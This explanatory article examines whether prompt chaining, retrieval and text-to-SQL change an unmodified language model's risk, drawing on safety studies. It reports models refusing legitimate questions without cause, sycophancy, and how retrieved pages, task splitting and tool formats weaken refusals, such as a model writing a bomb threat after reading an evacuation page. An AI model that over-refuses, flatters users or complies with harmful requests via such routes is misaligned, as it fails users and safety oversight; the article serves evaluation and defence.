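# Whether prompt chaining, retrieval and text-to-SQL change the risk profile of an unmodified language model

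## What do prompt chaining, retrieval and text-to-SQL add to an unmodified model?

Prompt chaining, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and text-to-SQL are three common ways to build a product on a large language model without retraining it. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next, which software uses to pick the answer piece by piece. Many companies rent a model from a developer like OpenAI or Google and write their own software around it. Prompt chaining splits a task into several calls to the model and feeds each call's output into the next. RAG searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Text-to-SQL has the model translate a question in everyday language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

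Vendors who retrain nothing are usually right to say that they have not changed the model. Some conclude that its risks are therefore unchanged too, and that the legal duties tied to the model stay with its developer. A Swiss supplier of AI software to banks takes this view of its duties under the European Union's AI Act, according to Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the added software does to the text going into the model and the text coming out.

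### Model and system

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that then determine how the network responds to an input. A prompt is the input text. Most products also use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software puts before every user's question. Rewriting either kind of prompt changes the network's input but not its weights.

"The model" can mean the network or the whole product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions from regulators, standards bodies and academic papers, found the line between "model" and "system" blurred, and proposed a sharper one. It defines a model as trained parameters, or weights, and an architecture, the plan of calculations that applies them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that ties these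 to any other components. System prompts, document databases and temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely next piece of text, therefore fall outside the model. An adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that a company attaches to a frozen network, is part of the model. Filters can fall inside or outside it, since some are trained networks too.

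The AI Act makes a similar distinction between models and systems. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

Developers rarely sell weights alone to their business customers. As Sun and colleagues point out, they often bundle the weights with safety filters and a system prompt and call the package a "model". A vendor that replaces the developer's system prompt with its own can truthfully say that the weights are unchanged, but it has changed the package that the developer put on the market.

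### A bank's internal assistant

A bank might give its loan officers an assistant. In the simplest version, a web page sends the system prompt and the officer's question to the model and displays the model's answer. Suppose an officer asks whether the bank can lend to a company less than two years old. The model has never received the bank's lending policy, so it gives a fluent summary of how banks generally treat young companies. The officer reads the summary and decides what to do.

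The bank then adds a prompt chain of three model calls to handle loan enquiries that arrive by email. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes prompt chaining as a sequence of steps in which each call processes the output of the previous one, with optional checks by ordinary code in between. Chaining is meant to improve accuracy by making each call an easier task, but the answer takes longer.

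| Call | Text that enters the model | Text that comes out | What the code does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's email, with an instruction to extract the company name, the amount and the purpose | Three labelled fields | Checks that no field is empty and that the amount is a number |
| 2 | The three fields and the bank's list of loan products, with a request to choose a product and list missing papers | A product name and a list of papers | Checks that the product exists |
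| 3 | The product name and the list of papers, with the bank's house style and a request to draft a reply | A draft letter | Puts the draft in the officer's outbox |

Only the first call contains the email. If the model misreads €50,000 as €500,000 in that call, the code accepts the figure because it is a number, and the second call treats it as fact. Aalto University's course material *Prompt chaining* warns that such errors can carry over from step to step and that adding steps does not by itself make a process more reliable. The bank could change what happens in the last cell of the table with one line of code, so that the letter goes straight to the customer, and the three calls would stay the same.

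Before anyone asks a question, **retrieval** software splits the bank's policy documents into short passages, or chunks. It computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and stores the embeddings in an index. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that cutting at a fixed length is fast but can break a text mid-thought. In the bank's policy, the rule against lending to companies under two years old might then end up in one chunk, and the exception for companies whose directors give a personal guarantee in the next.

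When the officer asks about the young company, the software searches the index both by meaning and by exact words. Searching by meaning finds passages that make the same point in different words, such as "newly founded firms", while searching by exact words works better for names, product codes and other rare terms. Like many systems, the software then merges the two rankings. A reranker, which scores passages more slowly but more accurately, may reorder the candidates before the software keeps the top few.

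Prompt assembly comes last. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a typical template, which opens with the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question", inserts five retrieved chunks and ends with the user's question. The bank's version would look much the same. The officer typed a dozen words, but the model receives perhaps a thousand as a single text, most of them written by people who did not have this question in mind. The model's answer follows the bank's own rule, but leaves out the exception if the search missed the second chunk. The code displays the answer with links to the passages.

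For **text-to-SQL** the bank connects the assistant to its loan records. The officer asks how many business loans at the Leeds branch are more than 30 days overdue. The code sends the model this question together with the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task in these terms: given a question and a schema, find the most probable query, which is correct only if running it returns what the question asked for. The model's output might be:

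```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM loans
WHERE loan_type = 'business'
  AND branch = 'Leeds'
  AND days_overdue > 30;
```

So far the model has only produced a few lines of text, which have had no effect. The code then passes the query to the database, which runs it under an account with certain permissions and returns a number, say 37. A second call gives the model the question and the number, and the model writes a sentence saying that Leeds has 37 such loans. The code shows that sentence to the officer.

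But suppose the database records these loans as "SME" rather than "business". The query is still valid SQL, so it runs without an error and returns zero, and the officer reads that Leeds has no overdue business loans. Dave and colleagues list matching everyday words to stored values among the core difficulties of text-to-SQL. The harm a bad query can do also depends on the database account's permissions. With read-only access to the loans table, the result is an answer that is wrong or reveals too much, but if the account can also change records, a query the model writes can delete some of them.

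A system described by any of these labels may still use a model whose weights have been changed. By default, RAG places passages in the prompt, but Tang and colleagues also describe methods that retrain the model to work with its search component or write the documents into the weights. Some text-to-SQL products use a frozen model with carefully built prompts, while others use a model trained further on SQL. If a vendor claims to have left the model unmodified, a buyer has to check that claim for the specific product.

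The bank's code also fixes the order of steps in all three layers. In an agent, by contrast, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. Agents use the same components, so a vendor can move from one design to the other without changing the model's weights.

### Where the risk sits

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, in the wording that the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The Act gives no formula for combining the two. A simple choice is the average, or expected, harm per call to the model:

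$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} P(x)\; P(y \mid x, w)\; \text{harm}(y, s)$$

Here *x* is the whole text that enters the model in one call, including the system prompt, any retrieved passages and any earlier outputs, and P(*x*) is how often that text occurs in the use in question. P(*y* | *x*, *w*) is the probability that a model with weights *w* answers input *x* with output *y*. The last term is the damage that *y* does in setting *s*, which covers who or what receives the output, which checks it must pass first, and what permissions it carries. The sum runs over all possible inputs and outputs.

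If the weights are unchanged, the same input gives the same output probabilities as before, provided that settings such as temperature also stay the same. The weights do not determine which inputs the bank's software sends or what actions an output can trigger. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates an agent into a set of parameters and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. According to the paper, changing the scaffold alone can alter the context the model receives, the actions available to it, and how software turns its output into actions.

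As a hypothetical example, suppose the model gives a seriously wrong answer to 1 in 1,000 short, plain questions and to 1 in 20 inputs that contain contradictory passages. If the bank's officers type only short, plain questions, the error rate is 0.1%. If the bank then adds a search layer that puts contradictory passages into a tenth of all inputs, the rate rises to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times as high, even though the model's weights have not changed.

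Even if the error rate stays at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm depends on the setting. A faulty query might cost €10 of an analyst's time if someone reads it before it runs, but €10,000 if code runs it directly on live records. The expected harm per call would then rise from €0.01 to €10.

Layers can also reduce the total risk. A search that gives the model the right policy clause replaces a hard input with an easier one, and a check that blocks every query except read-only ones removes the most harmful outputs. The formula gives no reason to expect layers to increase risk on balance. But keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee the same risk, because two of the formula's three terms can still change.

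In a prompt chain, harm counts only where an output leaves the chain and reaches a person, a database or some other system. The misread €50,000 in the first call leads to harm by changing the input to the second. In a chain, P(*x*) therefore depends on both the weights and the code that passes text between calls.

A developer's safety tests estimate the formula's sum for the inputs the developer chose and the setting it assumed. The results apply to the bank's assistant to the extent that the bank's inputs and setting are similar, which is an empirical question. Because the sum is an average, it can also give a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same score. A risk profile for the assistant should therefore list each possible harm separately, with its likelihood and severity.

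Whether the risk has changed is too broad a question for a single test. One part of it is what the model can do. The assistant can count overdue loans in Leeds only when it has database access, so adding a layer may extend the range of tasks, including harmful ones, that the same weights can carry out. The usual test is to give the model the same tasks with and without the layer.

A layer such as retrieval could make a model misbehave more or less often without giving it any new ability. For example, a model may be able to reveal a customer's debts to the wrong person but almost never do so, and adding a layer could change how often it does. Measuring that frequency takes many runs on inputs like those the layer produces, because a rate measured on short typed questions may not hold for prompts full of retrieved text.

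The last of the three factors is what a bad output can cause. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has model providers consider much the same three factors when they look for large-scale risks, and calls them capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances cover what a model's surroundings allow it to do. For the bank, much of what a bad output can cause depends on two things outside the model: the permissions of the database account and the line of code that determines whether a letter waits in the outbox or goes straight to the customer.

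## Does retrieval make the same model more likely to give harmful answers?

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using questions without retrieved text. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models and found that retrieval made most of them more likely to give harmful answers, even when the documents came from a clean collection.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

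The researchers took 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests and sorted them into 16 risk categories, such as malware, adult content and tailored financial advice. Each model answered every question first on its own and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia in its prompt. The researchers selected these from about 20 million paragraphs using BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a question. Nobody had planted malicious text in the collection. To classify the answers as safe or unsafe, the researchers used Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained for that task.

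Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. Without retrieval, it gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories, most often on legal advice, malware and financial advice. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, it did so in all 16, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem in nine categories. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told the models to use only the documents or to add their own knowledge.

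The obvious suspect is the documents, since even Wikipedia describes how some crimes work. An and colleagues had two models check every retrieved paragraph, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, mostly because articles on famous computer viruses can help someone who wants to write one. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer to 7.9% of the questions that came with safe documents and to 31.5% of those that came with unsafe ones. Weighting the two rates by how often each case occurred gives the overall figure:

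$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% \approx 9.2\%$$

Safe documents therefore account for about 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, or 82% of the unsafe answers. Replacing every unsafe set of documents with a safe one would have lowered the rate only to about 7.9%, which is about 26 times the rate without retrieval.

The table gives the share of unsafe answers for all eleven models. The last column applies the same weighting to each.

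| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
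| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

The last three rows are the exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers barely changed, and it was the safest model with retrieval. Zephyr was already so unsafe that adding documents made little difference. Gemma's apparent safety reflects how badly it did the task. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often on the mistaken grounds that the paragraphs held nothing relevant. Every other model answered at least 63% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. A low rate of harmful answers is hard to interpret without also testing whether the system answers ordinary questions.

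The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment used one document collection and one keyword search method. The judge makes mistakes, and what counts as unsafe depends on the use. For example, a law firm may want legal advice drawn from a database of statutes. Adversarial prompts that the researchers tuned against the model without retrieval mostly failed once retrieval changed the input, so attack tests on a model alone are a poor guide to how the same attacks will work on the whole system.

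These percentages also cover only harmful questions. A bank's loan officers rarely ask their assistant how to write malware, so a thirtyfold rise in the rate of harmful answers to such questions may add little to the bank's total risk. A chatbot open to the public gets such questions more often.

### How harmless text can lead to a harmful answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the documents were safe, and found two patterns. In some answers, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, given a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS, a model gave advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its training, even though its instructions were to use only the documents and it withheld those details when asked directly.

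A separate check confirmed that many models do not follow the instruction to answer only from the documents. When the researchers supplied random paragraphs that could not contain the answer, Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% of harmless questions correctly, which it could only have done using information from its training. Llama-3-8B did so for only 0.3%, but it also used information from its training to answer some harmful questions when the paragraphs were relevant to the question.

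The paper conjectures that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse direct harmful questions, may not carry over to summarising sources. It also suggests that relevant documents may make a topic look acceptable, and that once the model starts to answer, it uses whatever it knows in order to be helpful. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because they did not examine the models' internals.

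In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tried to separate the possible causes by pairing 320 harmful requests with real web pages and varying what the pages said. Eight open models fetched a page and then answered, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with one. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised it to 2.25. One model refused outright to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page that told fire wardens how to evacuate a building.

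Pages on unrelated topics had no such effect; the average score with them was 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. The harmful details often appeared nowhere in the page, and hiding the page's subject-specific words made the model refuse again. This is good evidence for the second pattern, in which on-topic text prompts the model to use what it already knows. It also makes the problem hard to fix, because a search has to return relevant pages to be useful.

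A controlled test from September 2026 partly contradicts this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) skipped the search step and gave five open models Wikipedia documents that contained the harmful answer, covered the same topic without the answer, or were random. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. With documents that were only on topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses at roughly their normal rate or below it. Phi-4 stayed slightly above its normal rate, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. Every model behaved most safely with random documents, which is evidence against the idea that a longer prompt alone weakens refusals.

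Both newer studies found that irrelevant text does not make harmful answers more likely, but they differ on how often relevant, harmless text leads to such answers. Part of the gap may come from the questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model write theirs from particular Wikipedia articles, so many require a specific fact that a small model may not remember. The requests in the web-page study are easier to answer from general knowledge. The studies also define "safe" differently. In the 2025 experiment, a paragraph about GPS tracking counted as safe even if a model could misuse it.

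Results also vary with the judge used to score the responses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three automated safety judges on the same responses and found that agreement between pairs ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The comparisons between conditions were much the same whichever judge they used, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than the exact percentage.

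### Newer models and live web search

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication. It also used BM25 and Wikipedia, but with other models, three documents per question and a different judge. On a mixed set of 919 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 16.2% without retrieval and 44.3% with it. The rate rose from 10.5% to 21.7% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B and from 5.9% to 9.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Retrieval mattered much less on prompts written to get around refusals, where Qwen2.5-7B already gave harmful answers to 81.7% without it.

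The same experiment included a search agent, in which the model decides whether to search. In this design, 29.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were harmful, a lower share than when the code added documents to every prompt. The model sometimes refused without searching.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access to Wikipedia or the live web. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests on its own, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the software. In tests of a small Llama model, a single document caused most of the change, and more documents added little. Web search made no measurable difference to the safety of that model's answers to 250 harmless prompts. An and colleagues also found that one document was enough to shift behaviour, but in their tests further documents tended to increase the harm.

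The strongest evidence on recent models covers deep-research systems, which plan a series of searches and write a report. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models and systems on 2,400 hazardous science questions. Its harm score combines how dangerous the question is, whether the model refused, how usable the information in the answer is, and how hard that information is to find. The study also used 600 legitimate questions containing alarming words to measure how often models refuse without good reason. It ran two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three existing models each, so the same model can be compared with and without the framework.

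| Model and framework | Hazardous questions refused | Legitimate questions refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 53.7% | 54.7% | 1.33 |
| with DeerFlow | 25.8% | 0% | 1.63 |
| with WebThinker | 12.1% | 0% | 2.52 |
| o3-mini alone | 73.2% | 34.7% | 0.72 |
| with DeerFlow | 34.2% | 0% | 1.56 |
| with WebThinker | 41.7% | 0% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.5-35B alone | 64.9% | 16.8% | 0.98 |
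| with DeerFlow | 52.5% | 88.3% | 0.66 |
| with WebThinker | 59.2% | 13.3% | 1.12 |

Five of the six model-framework combinations scored as more harmful than the model alone. With the frameworks, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini refused fewer hazardous requests and also fewer legitimate questions. The one combination that became less harmful, Qwen3.5-35B with DeerFlow, refused 88.3% of the legitimate questions. It may have scored as less harmful because it was less useful, like Gemma in the earlier experiment.

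Commercial products showed increases too. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions, while o3 Deep Research refused 45.0%. Google's Gemini Deep Research refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the answers it did give scored 29% higher for harm. These comparisons are weaker evidence about an unmodified model, because a developer may retrain a model before building it into its own research product. Deep-research systems also add planning to retrieval, so the results do not show how much of the increase comes from the retrieved documents.

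Simple retrieval seems to have little effect on better-trained models. When Nawal and colleagues gave six commercial models web pages that argued against the harmful request, the average score rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small change in the 2025 experiment fits this pattern. Because the effect varies so much between models, a vendor has to measure it for the one it uses. Li and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only without a research framework around them.

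### Remedies

Removing unsafe documents from the collection cannot achieve much if most harmful answers follow harmless documents. Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search results of an agent they had trained to search better, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 32.4% to 31.7%. Blocking unsafe search queries brought it to 30.5%. Filters also miss many unsafe documents. In the web-page study, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with the harmful act.

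Safety filters work better on the user's question if they are applied before the software adds documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) ran 6,795 harmful questions through five safety filters, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict in about 11% of cases, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Filters that check the model's answers changed their verdict in about 8% of cases when the passages were included. Asking the filters to reason harder, or warning them about the added context, helped only slightly.

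A filter without access to the retrieved documents cannot assess how they relate to the request, so Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on both together. It caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and blocked none of the 488 harmless ones. But when they replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the same page, it caught only 35.0%, so its detections depended mostly on the request. A filter on the finished answers reduced the rate of harmful answers to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without, but had a false-alarm rate of 21–25%.

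Safety instructions in the prompt are easy to add and sometimes effective. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. In one web-search setup, this raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 57% to 73%, close to its 75% without retrieval. In the same setup, a Mistral model's rate stayed at about 55%, far below its original 86%.

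The order of steps also matters. In the web-page study, harm fell from 2.66 to 2.44 on the five-point scale when the model fetched the page before seeing the harmful request. The study's proposed explanation is that a model is less inclined to refuse a request it has already begun to act on. However, the same change made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful, and all the open models still scored higher for harm than they did without a page.

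Systems that offer search as a tool may have a further problem, unrelated to what the search returns, because they usually describe each tool to the model in a structured, code-like format. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent with tools. By measuring activity inside three models, they traced most of the weakening to the format of the tool descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored much of the difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless requests, while extra text of the same length had done little to reduce that difference. In their remedy, the model first judges each request with the plain-text descriptions and uses the structured ones only if the request passes. Across four models, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to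 70.6% on average, with no change to the weights.

The largest reduction came from retraining. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers, safe answers and safe search queries. On the mixed set, 2.2% of its answers were harmful, compared with 32.4% for the version they had trained for accuracy alone, and it was about as accurate on ordinary questions. But retraining modifies the model, and a company that only rents access to one often cannot do it.

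## Does running a model through a chain of prompts change how safely it behaves?

A prompt chain can change a model's input without adding any outside text, because the software rewrites the task between calls. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which splits each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points.

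Gringras preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets:

- BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about people. Sometimes the passage contains the answer, and sometimes it does not, in which case the safe choice is "unknown".
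- TruthfulQA asks for the true answer from a list that includes popular misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test presents a user with strong opinions and counts an answer as safe if it does not simply side with the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which the study combined, contain 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

Code scored the multiple-choice answers, and another model judged the refusals.

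### Three scaffolds

In ReAct, the model writes a thought and names a tool, the code runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues, for up to five rounds. Gringras supplied a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the prompt. The models used a tool in about a quarter of cases. In the rest, ReAct amounted to a single call with extra instructions.

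In the critic scaffold, the model produces an answer in one call. In a second call, with different instructions, it checks that answer for anything unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false. It may then revise the answer once.

Map-reduce starts with a call that splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, answer one sub-question each without receiving the original question. A last call, the reducer, gets the original question and the workers' answers, then makes the final choice. The model decides how to split each question, whereas a developer fixed the steps of the bank's email chain in advance.

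### Small averages, large differences

The models gave safe answers to 75.9% of the questions when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had set 2 percentage points in advance as the smallest difference likely to matter for a decision to deploy a model, and the drops with ReAct and the critic were both smaller than that. The drop with map-reduce is equivalent to about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

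The averages conceal large differences between benchmarks. This table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic's average looks harmless only because gains elsewhere offset a loss on bias questions. The loss came from BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

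A follow-up experiment suggests why. In the chains it tested, the wording of the review step mattered more than the number of calls. Every chain made the same four calls, and only the instructions differed. With mild instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. Instructions to look hard for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. Many of the new errors were "unknown" answers to questions that the passage did answer. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 18.7 points.

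Models also reacted differently to the same scaffold. In the next table, the first column of figures shows the share of safe answers to direct calls, and the other columns show changes from it. The last column covers only the sycophancy test, which has no valid Gemini data.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
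| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Under map-reduce, the average share of safe answers on sycophancy barely changed across models, but Opus's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. When they did, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus included these details in its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama. This is only a correlation, and DeepSeek's share of safe answers fell by just 4.2 points even though it included them most often.

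### A change in safety or in measurement?

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found options in half of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The workers therefore usually answered open-ended questions, and the reducer had to match their answers to the original options.

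To test this explanation, Gringras added the options back to every worker prompt and reran 200 bias and truthfulness questions on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for Opus, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. Longer reasoning does not seem to cause the loss, since asking models to reason step by step without splitting the question left their scores about the same or slightly higher.

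Much of the drop could therefore be an artefact of the test. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two formats. On sycophancy, 33.7% of answers were safe with options and 53.3% without. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because code marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones. If the drop is mostly an artefact, map-reduce interferes with multiple-choice questions, which real users seldom ask, and leaves the model's underlying tendencies much the same.

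The first argument for a real change is that anyone who runs these models this way on these questions will get the worse answers, which is why Gringras calls the drop "operationally real". Under map-reduce, 91.9% of errors were confident wrong answers rather than failures to answer. DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. Products also have equivalents of answer options. For example, the bank's second call chooses from a list of loan products, and it would make similar mistakes if the chain dropped that list along the way.

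In the format experiment, open questions produced *higher* scores for bias and truthfulness, so the lack of answer options also does not explain the drop in safety by itself. The drop may instead occur when the reducer combines partial answers, but the experiments did not isolate that step.

Missing options can't explain the changes in refusals either, because the refusal benchmark has no options. Under map-reduce, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. GPT-5.2's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement. Splitting a task can hide its purpose from the model, since each call may contain only a harmless-looking fragment.

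Both readings count against relying on the developer's published scores to judge the assembled system. Either the benchmark stops working inside the scaffold, or the model behaves differently there than it did when the developer tested it. In both cases a vendor has to test its own chain, preferably with tasks in the form its users will submit them.

### How far the results reach

The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Gringras calls these proxies and did not test scaffolds for more serious dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. None of the scaffolds retrieved outside documents, so the results don't show how chaining and retrieval combine. Each comparison covers only one implementation of a scaffold, including its internal prompts, so another team's map-reduce could behave differently.

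Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, was the main tool for building the test software, so Gringras repeated the analysis without Opus's scores. Map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points. Opus's scores are therefore unlikely to have driven the result, but choices made while developing the software could still favour some models. Gringras recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

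Gringras also tested three widely used agent frameworks, LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, on 50 questions per configuration. On the same BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with the study's own map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with LangChain's version, which also gives every worker the original question. It fell 24 points with a sequential LangChain chain that included instructions to look for bias, and 6 when one agent handed questions to another in OpenAI's SDK. Each question is worth 2 points at this sample size, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The large gap between the two map-reduce versions fits the explanation that lost information causes much of the decline.

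In CrewAI, adding a third agent to rule on the bias checker's corrections raised the number of correct answers from 42 to 48 out of 50. On a larger set of 150, the third agent reversed 26 of the checker's 29 mistaken corrections and introduced no new errors.

These runs also showed that automated scoring can be fragile. One piece of code searched long answers for a single capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer. Fixing the bug reduced the gap between two frameworks on a factual test from 48 points to 15.

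### Evidence from other agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested scaffolds built for chemistry and biology. They sent 50 undisguised harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five science agents. A request counted as a failure if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests by itself. The failure rate stayed at 2% in an agent called STELLA, but rose to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. For GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the test, none of the five agents raised the rate. Across all 20 combinations of model and agent, the rate rose in ten, stayed the same in six and fell in four. Some of these changes involve only one or two requests. The agents add tools and context as well as extra calls, and Lee and colleagues did not determine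 which of these caused the increases.

*SABER* (2026) ran 13 models through three coding-agent scaffolds on the same 100 tasks and found that the average share of safe outcomes was almost the same in each (26.2%, 25.5% and 26.0%). The models also kept nearly the same ranking. But agents were unable to do the task more than 20% of the time with two of the scaffolds, compared with 11.3% with the third, a simple hand-written loop.

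*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds, including the commercial products Codex and Claude Code. It paired each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin to distinguish agents that avoid harm from agents that cannot do the work. The choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more, while weaker models were vulnerable in every scaffold. Even a strong combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless twins but caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks. The two findings are compatible because average safety across many models can stay the same while the safety of individual models changes.

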